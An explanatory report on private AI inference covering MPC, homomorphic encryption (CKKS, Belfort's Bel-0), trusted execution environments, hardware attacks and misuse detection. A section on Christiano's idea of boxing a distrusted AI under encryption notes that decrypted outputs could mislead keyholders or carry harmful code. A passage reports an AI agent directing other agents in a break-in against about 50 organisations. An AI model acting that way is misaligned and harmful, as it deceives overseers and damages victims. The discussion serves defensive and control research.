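The company running a model normally receives users' prompts in readable form, because a computer has to read its inputs to calculate with them. Private training, unlearning and filtering don't hide prompts from the company, since they only change what is in the model.

Two kinds of cryptography let a provider run a model on a user's input without being able to read the input or the answer, which is called private inference. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) splits the data among several computers so that none of them can read it alone. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a single computer calculate on data without decrypting it.

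### Multiplying numbers that nobody can see

Suppose two servers, A and B, have to add and multiply the numbers 7 and 5 without learning them. All arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, so 107 counts as 7 and −4 counts as 96. The user splits each number into two shares that add up to it, choosing A's share at random, and sends each server its share. The servers also hold shares of a triple, which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c.

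| Number | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| x = 7 | 62 | 45 |
| y = 5 | 91 | 14 |
| a = 4 | 30 | 74 |
| b = 9 | 58 | 51 |
| c = 36 | 81 | 55 |

B's share of x is 45, but x could still be any value from 0 to 99, depending on A's share. A's share is 62, which also leaves all of those values possible.

To add x and y, the servers don't need to communicate. A adds its two shares and gets 53, B gets 59, and 53 + 59 = 112, which counts as 12. Multiplication is harder because (62 + 45) × (91 + 14) includes products such as 62 × 14, whose factors are on different servers. The triple solves this:

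1. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. A gets 32 and 33, and B gets 71 and 63.
2. The servers exchange these results and add them. Both now know that d = x − a = 3 and e = y − b = −4.
3. Each server calculates a share of the product, using the identity x·y = c + d·b + e·a + d·e. A gets 81 + 3·58 − 4·30 − 12 = 123, which counts as 23. B leaves out the final d·e, which must enter the sum only once, and gets 55 + 3·51 − 4·74 = −88, which counts as 12.
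4. The user adds 23 and 12 and gets 35.

The servers learn nothing about x from d, because a was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. They can use each triple only once, because if they subtracted the same a from two secret numbers, the results would reveal the difference between those numbers. The servers can prepare a stock of triples before the user sends anything, or get them from a third party.

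The protection fails if A and B combine their shares, so two servers with the same owner offer none. The user's own device can replace one server, but it must then take part in the whole calculation. The protocol above also assumes that both servers follow the rules. Stronger versions detect cheating but require more computation and communication.

### Why the nonlinear steps cause most of the communication

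Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, which suits MPC well. The servers can use one large triple for a whole matrix product and exchange messages only once. If both servers know the weights, as with an open-weight model, each can multiply its shares by the weights without exchanging messages.

Between these multiplications, a transformer (the design behind most language models) applies functions that are not simple sums and products. One of them is softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

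softmax(zᵢ) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

Other steps divide by a square root or treat positive and negative numbers differently. Checking whether a number is positive is difficult when it is split into shares. Suppose sums wrap around at 100, with 0 to 49 standing for themselves and 50 to 99 standing for negative numbers. The shares 62 and 45 then add up to 7, while 62 and 25 add up to 87, which stands for −13. A holds 62 in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. The servers have to break their shares into bits and add them bit by bit, and every carry requires a multiplication that depends on earlier ones. With 64-bit numbers, even a fast method needs about six rounds of messages for one comparison.

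Exponentials also take several rounds. The servers can use the approximation

e^z ≈ (1 + z/256)^256

which takes eight squarings in a row. For z = −1 it gives 0.3672, while the true value is 0.3679. Each squaring has to wait for the previous one, and the division in softmax comes after that.

If each of a model's 32 layers took 50 rounds, one token would take 1,600 rounds. With a delay of 20 milliseconds per round, the servers would spend 32 seconds on each token just waiting for messages. Putting the servers in the same building would cut the delay, but users would then find it harder to believe that the two operators are independent.

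### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

FHE needs only one server. The user encrypts the prompt and sends it, the server runs the model on the encrypted data, and the user decrypts the answer. Kun (2026) writes in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* that the server learns nothing about the inputs, the outputs or anything in between unless somebody breaks the cryptography. HEIR is Google's software for turning ordinary programs into ones that work on encrypted data.

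CKKS, an encryption scheme named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, is well suited to neural networks because it gives approximate answers, and neural networks tolerate small errors. A toy version shows how it works. The secret key s is 7, and all arithmetic keeps the last four digits. To encrypt 3.2, the user multiplies it by 100, picks a random number a = 451 and a small random error of 1, and calculates

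b = 320 + 1 − a·s = 321 − 3,157 = −2,836, which counts as 7,164

The ciphertext is the pair (7,164, 451). To decrypt it, the user calculates b + a·s = 7,164 + 3,157 = 10,321, keeps 321 and divides by 100, which gives 3.21.

Encrypting 1.5 in the same way, with a = 823 and an error of −2, gives (4,387, 823). The server adds the two ciphertexts without the key and gets (1,551, 1,274). The user decrypts this as 1,551 + 1,274·7 = 10,469, or 4.69. The exact sum is 4.7.

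The small errors make the encryption secure. Without them, anyone who knew a few messages and their ciphertexts could find the key by solving ordinary equations. In the real scheme, a, b and s are polynomials with many thousands of coefficients. Finding s from the noisy equations is a problem called ring learning with errors (Ring-LWE), which cryptographers believe is very hard. Polynomials also make the scheme faster, because one ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers and the server can add or multiply them all in one operation.

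Publishing a decrypted value with its error can also reveal the secret key. If the user publishes 321, anyone who has the ciphertext can solve 7,164 + 451·s = 321 and find that the key, s, is 7. The cryptographers Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that this kind of attack worked on real CKKS software. Users therefore have to round decrypted results or add noise to them before sharing them.

### Growing noise and bootstrapping

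When the server multiplies two ciphertexts, it multiplies their errors too. In the toy example, the decrypted product is 321 × 148 = 47,508 instead of 320 × 150 = 48,000. (The calculation has to keep more than four digits here.) Both factors were multiplied by 100, so the server divides the result by 100 and gets 475 instead of 480, which represents 4.75 instead of 4.8. The errors of 1 and −2 in the factors have become an error of −5 in the product.

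Dividing by 100 also permanently reduces the number of digits the server can keep by two. Every multiplication uses up digits this way, and after a fixed number of multiplications none are left. The product also contains the square of the secret key s, so the server needs evaluation keys, which are encrypted data that let it turn the product back into an ordinary ciphertext without learning s. Other evaluation keys let it move numbers around within a ciphertext.

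A language model needs far more multiplications than one ciphertext allows. The solution is bootstrapping, which Craig Gentry invented in 2009 and which gives the server fresh room to calculate without decrypting anything. In CKKS, the server starts treating the old ciphertext as one with more digits. This creates a new problem, because anything above the fourth digit used to vanish and now doesn't. The ciphertext for 3.2 would decrypt to 10,321 instead of 321, and the server has to remove the extra 10,000 without seeing it. It can do this with a wave that repeats every 10,000:

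(10,000 / 2π) · sin(2π · 10,321 / 10,000) ≈ 319

Close to zero, a sine wave is almost a straight line, so the result is close to 321. Real systems keep the message much smaller relative to the length of the wave, which makes the difference tiny. The server can't calculate a sine on encrypted data either, so it uses a polynomial that closely approximates it.

### Polynomials in place of softmax

Polynomials are the answer to nearly every nonlinear step, because they require only additions and multiplications. For the exponentials in softmax, the server can use repeated squaring as in MPC. To divide by a sum S, it can start with a guess y for 1/S and repeatedly replace it:

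y ← y · (2 − S·y)

If S is 4 and the guess is 0.2, the next values are 0.24, 0.2496 and 0.249999. But if S is 12, the same guess gives −0.08, then −0.24, and later values move even further from the right answer. The server can't detect this, so developers have to work out in advance how large every number in the model can get and choose polynomials that are accurate over the whole range. A wider range requires more multiplications and therefore more bootstrapping.

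Some designs avoid computing nonlinear functions on encrypted data by leaving those steps to the user's device. The server does the encrypted matrix multiplications and sends back the result, and the device decrypts it, applies the nonlinear function and encrypts it again. This requires constant communication. It also shows the user the model's internal values, which a provider that keeps its weights secret may not want.

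### From minutes per token to Bel-0

Even small models are slow under encryption. In July 2026, a team at a hackathon run by the IETF, the internet's main standards body, presented a program that decides whether an encrypted picture shows a cat. The picture was 32 by 32 pixels, or about 3 kilobytes. Its encrypted form took up about 192 megabytes and the evaluation keys another 1.8 gigabytes. The calculation took 77.8 seconds on an ordinary processor. The examples that Kun and Google published for HEIR a few weeks later were also small models.

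Researchers have nevertheless made rapid progress with language models. In 2023, a system called PUMA used MPC to run LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on three servers, taking about five minutes per token. *EncryptedLLM* (2025) moved FHE to graphics processors, which made one pass through GPT-2 over 200 times faster than on an ordinary processor. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) is a conference tutorial on techniques for keeping the calculation encrypted from start to finish.

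On 30 November 2026, the Belgian company Belfort released Bel-0, which runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B entirely under FHE on eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. The company's announcement, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026), gives its speed as about two tokens per second, and Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a more exact figure of 1.7. *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best academic prototype, Sylph, produced 0.083 tokens per second, so Bel-0 is about 20 times as fast.

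Bel-0 uses CKKS and Llama's original weights, and it runs every step under encryption, including choosing the next token. The approximations hardly affect the output. Faisal reports that Bel-0 chose a different token from the unencrypted model about 85 times in 304,061 tokens, or 0.028% of the time.

Running models on encrypted data is still very slow and expensive. Bel-0 is roughly 70 times slower than the same model without encryption, and eight of the most powerful processors on the market produce only about 6,100 tokens an hour. Faisal compares 2,800 tokens per dollar for Bel-0 with 5.6 million for the ordinary model, a factor of 2,000. The 2,800 figure is Belfort's estimate for a future version in which several users share a processor. The preview serves one user at a time, which makes each request more expensive.

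A prompt can have at most 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together at most 513. Each conversation has only one question and one answer, because including earlier exchanges would require a longer context. Belfort suggests using the system for overnight work such as sorting or summarising documents. Belfort plans a 27-billion-parameter model for 2027 and, by 2029, special hardware meant to make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house.

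For now, a company with confidential data can get the same answers much more cheaply by running Llama 3.1 8B on its own computer. The model is free to download and takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the evaluation keys that a Bel-0 user would have to upload take up about 45 gigabytes. FHE will become useful when it can run models that users can't run themselves, either because the models are too large or because their developers won't release the weights. Bel-0 shows that the method works on a complete language model, but frontier models are far larger.

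### One key for everyone

Faisal reports that all users of Belfort's public demo shared one secret key, which Belfort stored on its own servers. Belfort could therefore have decrypted any prompt it received, even though the demo's own page promises that "only you can read the answer". De Poorter writes that the key never leaves the user's hands, which should make the answer unreadable to Belfort and to the company whose computers it rents, but the public demo did not work this way.

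Anyone who intercepted an encrypted message to Belfort's demo could also decrypt it, because Belfort published the seed, the number from which its software generates the key. The company discloses this in its list of limitations and tells people to enter only test data. The demo page also carries a warning, next to an invitation to ask "what you'd never tell the cloud".

Belfort says it used a shared key because the server needs a separate 45-gigabyte set of evaluation keys for every secret key, so a million users would need 45 million gigabytes of storage. Generating one user's keys takes about an hour, according to Faisal. Belfort reports that testers have run Bel-0 with their own keys, and it plans to give every customer a separate key. The demo showed that a server can run a language model on ciphertexts, but because visitors shared a key, they had no more privacy than they would with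 a company that promises not to look at their data.

Individual keys would still leave some gaps. The server sees when a request arrives, how large it is and which network address it comes from. Users also have to trust the software that encrypts their prompts, which in the demo comes from Belfort's website. FHE also doesn't prove that the server ran the right program. A dishonest provider could run a cheaper model and still return a valid ciphertext.

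### The lattice results of 2026

An attacker who could solve Ring-LWE could read CKKS ciphertexts. Cryptographers usually study Ring-LWE as a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The polynomials in Ring-LWE give these lattices extra algebraic structure, which makes encryption much faster but might also help an attacker.

On the day that Belfort released Bel-0, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that an internal Claude model had found. The most important is an algorithm for quantum computers that solves certain structured-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE. Its running time, as given in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), is

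n^(O(log n))

when the number of polynomials in each part of the problem is fixed. Here n is the degree, roughly the number of coefficients in each polynomial, and O(log n) stands for some constant times log n. CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, some of whom saw the results two weeks early.

This kind of formula grows far more slowly than an exponential one. If n rises from 256 to 65,536, an algorithm that takes 2^n steps goes from 2^256 steps to 2^65,536, while one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps goes from 2^64 to 2^256. These figures only illustrate growth, and the real attack takes vastly more steps. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the lattice-based standards that NIST chose to resist quantum computers.

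CIRG therefore concludes that the attack is much less effective against these standards than existing attacks, which nobody is close to being able to carry out. It expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It advises continuing the move to the new standards at the highest security level that each application can support.

Aaronson (2026), a quantum computing researcher, is more pessimistic about the theory in *Now It Can Be Told*. He wrote just before the papers appeared that Ring-LWE no longer counts as hard for quantum computers if the result is correct, and that researchers often improve impractical algorithms. This doesn't contradict CIRG's assessment, which is about the resources the attack requires today. Aaronson expects cryptographers to switch to lattices without the extra structure. Anthropic found no better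 attack on those, and CIRG regards some of the other results as evidence that they are secure. Switching would make CKKS much less efficient, because it uses the structure to pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext.

CIRG's statement doesn't mention homomorphic encryption, and nobody appears to have published an assessment of what the attack means for it. Goldwasser (2026) writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that threatening "today's deployed systems" would take astronomical resources, but this judgement is about lattice systems in general. Goldwasser won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption.

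The verdict on NIST's standards doesn't automatically apply to CKKS, because the two use very different degrees. The standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), while CKKS systems that use bootstrapping typically have degrees in the tens of thousands. CIRG notes that the attack's advantage over older methods increases with the degree. However, the computation the attack requires also increases with the degree, and Ryan points out that several other settings, such as the size of the errors, strongly affect whether an attack works. The degree alone therefore doesn't show whether CKKS is more or less exposed than the standards, and the answer has to be calculated for real systems.

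CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that don't need a quantum computer and take slightly less than exponential time. It doesn't estimate how much computation these attacks would take in practice.

Any weakness would matter for prompts that people send today, since an attacker can store ciphertexts and decrypt them years later. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) names this as the main risk for ordinary encrypted connections. For those connections, CIRG recommends combining two schemes with different mathematical foundations. That is much harder with FHE, because the server would have to remove a second layer of encryption before calculating. The second layer would therefore protect the prompt on its way to the server, but not from the provider.

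Some news reports confused these results with another discovery. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's new standards. As of that date, no one was publicly known to have broken encryption in practical use.

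### What encryption does for safety

Encryption hides the data but doesn't change the model's behaviour. If Llama 3.1 8B gives a harmful answer to a plain prompt, it will almost certainly give the same answer to an encrypted one. A backdoor trigger still works, because the encrypted calculation produces the same result as the ordinary one. A user who finds the right prompt can also still extract the text of a memorised book and decrypt it on their own computer. FHE and MPC therefore can't replace methods that try to make the model itself safer.

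Running a model on encrypted data prevents the provider from searching conversations for signs of misuse. The provider could run a filter under encryption, but only the user could decrypt the result. Refusal training still works, and the provider can still check customers' identities and limit how many requests they make. But the provider would struggle to distinguish a customer who repeatedly tries jailbreaks from any other heavy user.

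Bel-0 hardly makes this problem worse, because anyone can already run Llama 3.1 8B at home without supervision. An encrypted service for a frontier model would be different, because it would give users abilities they can't get from a model they download.

The safety benefits come from protecting secrets. An attacker who breaks into the server finds only ciphertexts. An outside evaluator could use the same tools to test a secret model, but would need separate proof that the developer had run the right model.

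### Running a distrusted AI under encryption

In a 2010 forum post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Paul Christiano proposed protecting people from an untrusted AI system by encrypting it and running it under FHE, with the key kept elsewhere. Nobody could understand its outputs until the keyholder decrypted them, so it couldn't send messages to the people operating the computer. Exploiting the hardware would also be difficult, because the computer performs the same sequence of operations whatever the encrypted numbers are. Christiano assumed that researchers would have an automatic way to certify that an output was safe, and that they would release only certified outputs.

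*Building Safe A.I.*, a 2017 programming tutorial by Andrew Trask, trains a small encrypted neural network. Trask pointed out that a thief who copies the network can't use it without the key, and that the keyholder can decrypt single predictions without releasing the network.

Encryption protects against theft as long as the key is safe, but it gives weaker protection against the AI itself, because people build AI systems to use their answers. Once the keyholder decrypts an answer, it can mislead them or contain harmful code, just as it could without encryption. Nobody yet knows how to certify that an advanced system's output is safe, and a developer who could do so would have much less need for the encryption.

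Trask also argued that the outside world would look encrypted to the AI. This is doubtful, because a network under FHE performs the same calculation as an ordinary one, so it can use its input and what it learned in training just as well.

The way people now use AI makes the proposal harder to apply. An agent that writes software or operates a computer takes many actions an hour, and the keyholder would have to decrypt each one before it took effect. If a program did this automatically, the agent would be no more confined than an unencrypted one. A person would have to judge every action, which they could do equally well with an unencrypted model at a small fraction of the cost.

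## Private inference in protected hardware

Homomorphic encryption is slow because the server has to calculate with encrypted numbers. A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets the processor read a prompt but hides it from the people who operate the computer. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory and blocks every other program, including the operating system, from reaching the protected area. Inside that area, the model runs on unencrypted numbers at nearly its normal speed. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes this as separating the company that runs the chip, such as a cloud company, from the chip maker that secures it.

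Early TEEs had little memory and ran only software written specially for them, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Intel and AMD now sell server processors that can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs ordinary software. Nvidia's recent GPUs, the chips that do most of a language model's arithmetic, have a mode that offers similar protection.

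### One request, step by step

Users need evidence that the machine receiving their prompt is really protected and runs the program they expect. The hardware starts collecting this evidence when the machine starts up. It takes a fingerprint m of each piece of software and combines it with a running value R:

R_new = H(R_old, m)

Here H is a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length. As a toy example, suppose H multiplies the old value by 7, adds m and keeps the last two digits. Three components with the fingerprints 12, 30 and 5 take R from 0 to 12, then 14, then 3. If somebody alters the second component and its fingerprint becomes 31, R ends at 10 instead. Real hash functions produce much longer numbers, and finding different software with the same final value should be infeasible.

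Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design for such a service. A typical request works like this:

1. The protected machine creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key in protected memory and puts the public key into an attestation, together with the software fingerprints.
2. The hardware signs the attestation with a secret key of its own. The GPU supplies a second signed report.
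3. The user's software, called the client, checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with those of the published program. If anything differs, it sends nothing.
4. The client encrypts the prompt with the machine's public key and sends it through the provider's network, which can't read it.
5. A program inside the protected area decrypts the prompt and passes it to the model. The processor encrypts the data again for the short trip to the GPU.
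6. The machine encrypts the model's answer with a key from the client, and only the client can decrypt it.

The signed attestation has to include the public key. If the key arrived separately, anyone between the user and the machine could substitute their own, read the prompt and pass it on. As with FHE, the timing and size of requests stay visible, a risk that Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges.

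### What users have to trust

Users have to trust the chip maker most of all. Nvidia builds a secret signing key into each GPU at the factory, and anyone who obtained one could sign false attestations. Chip makers and cloud companies also supply low-level software that outsiders can't inspect, and Cohere acknowledges that some of the software its service depends on is closed source. Attestation can confirm that this software is genuine and identify its version, but it can't show what the software does.

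A matching fingerprint shows that the machine loaded the published program, but somebody still has to read the source code to check that the program doesn't copy prompts elsewhere. The fingerprint identifies only the compiled version that the machine runs. An attacker who controls the computer that compiles the program could add malicious code that doesn't appear in the source. The most convincing remedy that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. Outsiders can then compile the source and compare the results.

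A dishonest provider could also give one targeted user a different list of approved fingerprints. A public log that nobody can edit secretly makes this much harder. Every client checks against the same log, so a malicious version would have to appear there permanently, where researchers could find it.

### The cost in speed

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* compares a 397-billion-parameter model running on B300 GPUs with the protection on and off. Turning it on reduced throughput, measured in tokens produced per second, by 1.0% to 7.5% in 14 tests. The article's headline figure of 98% of normal performance is slightly high, because the average over these tests is about 96%. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) also measured a loss of a few percent on B200 GPUs in a correctly configured system.

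Yin and Wang (2026) found a much larger loss of 13–27% on two kinds of Nvidia GPU, including the B300. They work for Phala, a company that sells private inference, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the loss. The GPU itself multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delay came from its connection to the protected virtual machine, where each transfer takes a fixed extra time and transfers have to wait for one another. A fixed delay of 10 microseconds would make a 100-microsecond job take 10% longer, but a 1,000-microsecond job only 1% longer. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) had reported the same bottleneck in the previous generation of chips. Nvidia's test used software modified to reduce these delays, which may explain much of the difference.

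Even with a 27% loss of throughput, a provider needs only about 1.4 times as many GPUs to do the same work. Bel-0, the encrypted service described earlier, is about 70 times slower than ordinary inference, on a far smaller model. Of the two, only protected hardware can currently run frontier models at a reasonable price.

### What the services let outsiders check

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It originally ran only on Apple's own chips. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to record the fingerprint of every program in a public log and to release the software for inspection. A user's device sends data only to machines whose software is in the log. Apple also publishes some of the source code, offers tools for running the system on a Mac, and pays researchers who find flaws.

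Apple can take up to 90 days to release a program after adding it to the log. During that time, users may rely on software that outsiders haven't been able to examine. The log would still preserve evidence of a malicious version, which should deter Apple or a rogue employee from using one, but researchers might discover it only after it had done harm.

In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen signing key should not be enough to deceive a device. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system. It said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

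Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added protected hardware to its Model Vault service on 16 September 2026, at no extra charge. The company says its build process and the software inside the protected machine are open source, and it uses an Intel service to check attestations. But Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere planned to publish the full serving software, so outsiders may not have been able to inspect all of it at launch.

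A Cohere director told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for every request or only when the machine starts. NVIDIA says attestation is normally a one-time step at startup. Checking more often would help a client notice that it had reached a different machine, but the client can't detect later tampering from a fingerprint of the software as loaded.

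OpenAI announced on 25 November 2026 that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service is in alpha and has no date for general release. OpenAI says that outsiders can verify its security, but Faisal mentions no published code or public log. A companion system looks for misuse without showing the conversations to OpenAI's staff.

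Anthropic has published the design paper with Pattern Labs but does not appear to have announced a service based on it. The paper requires source code that everyone involved can audit. If the developer and the cloud company share the code only with each other, users still have to trust what those companies say it does.

### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, several academic teams placed inexpensive devices between a server's processor and its memory. The processors encrypted their memory, but the same data at the same address always produced the same ciphertext, so the researchers could recognise repeated values. In some cases they recovered the keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one and read every prompt that users send to it.

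These attacks require physical access to a server, which rules out most hackers but not the company that runs the data centre, its employees, or a government that can force access. This is a serious weakness because the hardware is supposed to protect users who don't trust the operator. Cohere says its design doesn't fully eliminate the risk from deep physical access.

Apple's original design considers an attacker with physical access. Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution, seals it with a tamper switch, and checks it again when it arrives at the data centre. Apple also tries to stop anyone from steering a particular person's requests to a compromised machine. An outside company hides the user's network address, and only some of the machines can decrypt each request. If 5 machines out of 1,000 can decrypt a given request, someone who has compromised one machine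 can read about 0.5% of requests and can't choose whose they are.

Attestation can also be out of date. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, some vulnerable Intel systems in 2022 still had valid signatures and counted as trusted months after researchers had disclosed the flaws.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported a different problem, found by a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A client could verify a genuine protected server but then encrypt its data for a compromised one, because attestation shows which software is running but doesn't necessarily show where. The researchers tested seven methods for tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The problem affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI.

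Trail of Bits, a security company, found several flaws in that system before its launch, and Meta fixed them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that every input left out of the fingerprint can become a vulnerability. For instance, if a program reads a settings file that the hardware doesn't measure, the operator can change the program's behaviour without changing its fingerprint.

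### The November 2026 failures

Two companies that market protected hardware as their main advantage suffered real attacks in late 2026. The evidence comes mainly from *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* by Miller (2026), who has audited such systems as a volunteer.

The security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets into prompts, sent them to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three companies, apparently including Phala. The breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection of its trusted execution environment (TEE). The attacker also had to break into a monitoring system outside the TEE. Miller concludes that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. An outside developer had previously reported similar problems with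 Phala's live service.

Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker ran malicious code inside NEAR AI's trusted execution environment (TEE). The attacker used administrative functions in the company's model-serving software that should have required a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. A second flaw let outside requests reach these functions. The TEE worked as intended. It protects whatever program the company loads, including one with security flaws.

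Miller also describes a flaw in the encryption offered by Venice, a company that resells access to models running in TEEs. The key for encrypting the answer travelled outside the encrypted part of the request, where Venice's server could replace it. A dishonest employee, or anyone who broke into that server, could have substituted their own key and read the answers, though the report does not show that anyone did. Signing the machine's public key prevents the same kind of substitution for requests sent to the machine.

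Publishing the code gave limited protection. Volunteers had warned in August that NEAR AI's administrative functions needed no password, but they missed the two flaws that made the attack possible. Four volunteer reviews of Venice's code, including one by Miller, also missed the encryption flaw. According to Miller, the software these companies use has had just one professional audit, in 2025, which covered only a shared component. Miller knows of no private inference provider that pays outsiders to find flaws in this software.

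These findings are about small providers. The three that OpenRouter disconnected handle at most 0.5% of its traffic, and Apple and Meta have spent far more on outside review. But larger providers also have to configure every server correctly and keep ordinary software flaws out of the protected area.

### Is protected hardware good enough?

Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, argue against relying on TEEs for private messages. They write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Secure messaging apps encrypt a message on the sender's phone and decrypt it on the recipient's, which gives users a mathematical guarantee that the company can't read it. An AI feature that runs on the phone is less worrying, but some features need a company's server, and the EFF questions whether a TEE there solves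 the problem.

*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, an article by dkg for the American Civil Liberties Union, goes further. It argues that the technology's promises rest on "shaky foundations", especially against a company as powerful as Meta, and that users who want AI in their chats should run it on their own devices. The physical attacks support this argument, because Meta controls the machines that are supposed to keep messages secret from it.

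Supporters compare protected hardware with the usual arrangement, in which the provider can read everything and promises not to misuse it. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, argues that privacy needs a credible technical basis as well as a promise. People who don't feel safe asking a chatbot about a worrying symptom may not ask at all. Courts can also override a company's promise by ordering it to hand over conversations, which it can't do if it can't read or store them. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out that a lawsuit by the *New York Times* forced OpenAI to produce 20 million user conversations.

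The two sides mostly address different situations. Sending a message to a TEE creates a new risk if the message would otherwise stay on two phones. But when a prompt would go to an AI company anyway, even an imperfect TEE makes the prompt harder for employees, hackers and courts to read. This benefit disappears if the provider leaves the protection off, as Phala did, and users can find out only if their software checks for it.

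### Protecting the weights

The same hardware can protect a developer's model weights from the company that runs the machines. A developer could then rent computers from a cloud company, or install a model on a customer's premises, without handing over a copy that somebody could use elsewhere. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) lists protecting model weights and protecting users' privacy as the two aims of its work with Anthropic.

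The weights stay encrypted in ordinary storage, and a separate key service holds the decryption key. When the protected machine starts, it sends the key service an attestation containing a new public key. The service checks the attestation, encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it back. Only the protected machine can decrypt the reply, so only it can load the model.

The security of the weights depends heavily on where the key service runs. The cloud company's own key service is the easiest to use, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could change its rules and decrypt the weights. A service on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer has to build it securely and check attestations correctly. In the strictest arrangement, the key service runs inside the TEE and the key never leaves it.

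Pattern Labs and Anthropic connect this to a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. The top two are for models with dangerous capabilities and should withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable governments. At these levels, RAND recommends using TEEs, when they are available, that create and store the key internally, run audited code and resist physical attacks. The 2025 attacks suggest that ordinary server processors don't resist physical attacks by themselves, so the data centre still needs guards, tamper detection and trustworthy staff.

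Preventing weight theft matters for safety because a thief could do anything that people can do with an open-weight model, including removing its refusals and reversing any unlearning. This protection does nothing for models whose weights are already public, and it doesn't make any model behave better for people with legitimate access.

TEEs also protect against only one way of losing the weights. An unencrypted backup or a copy left over from training would be an easier target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying unencrypted copies once the protected version is ready or, for the most dangerous models, training inside a TEE so that even the developer never has direct access to the weights. Customers could also distil a copy from a model's answers without access to the weights.

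If attackers can run code inside the protected area, as they did at NEAR AI, the encryption no longer hides the weights from them. An attacker could also start an old version of the software, exploit a known flaw in it and request the key. The developer therefore has to withdraw a version's access to the key as soon as anyone finds such a flaw.

Thieves could store the encrypted weights and decrypt them years later, as they could with encrypted prompts. A breakthrough against the signatures on attestations would be more urgent, since it would let attackers request the key immediately. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the unnamed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 affect these signatures.

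## Detecting misuse without reading conversations

Under zero data retention, a provider can still run an automatic check on each request as it arrives. But because it keeps no records, it can't connect a suspicious request with one from last week or from another account.

In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about the weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Many system administrators have good reasons to ask each of these questions, but together the questions may point to a planned break-in. Real operations can be more spread out. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one that Anthropic documented in September. It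 targeted about 50 organisations, and an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose one request in a million is malicious, and an automatic check flags 99% of malicious requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a billion requests, 1,000 are malicious, and the check catches 990 of them. It also flags about a million harmless ones, so there are roughly a thousand false alerts for every true one. Catching the other ten malicious requests would hardly change this ratio. Even if the check flagged only 0.01% of harmless requests, there would still be about a hundred false alerts per true one.

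The same calculation in terms of odds shows how much a second piece of evidence can help:

odds after a flag = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

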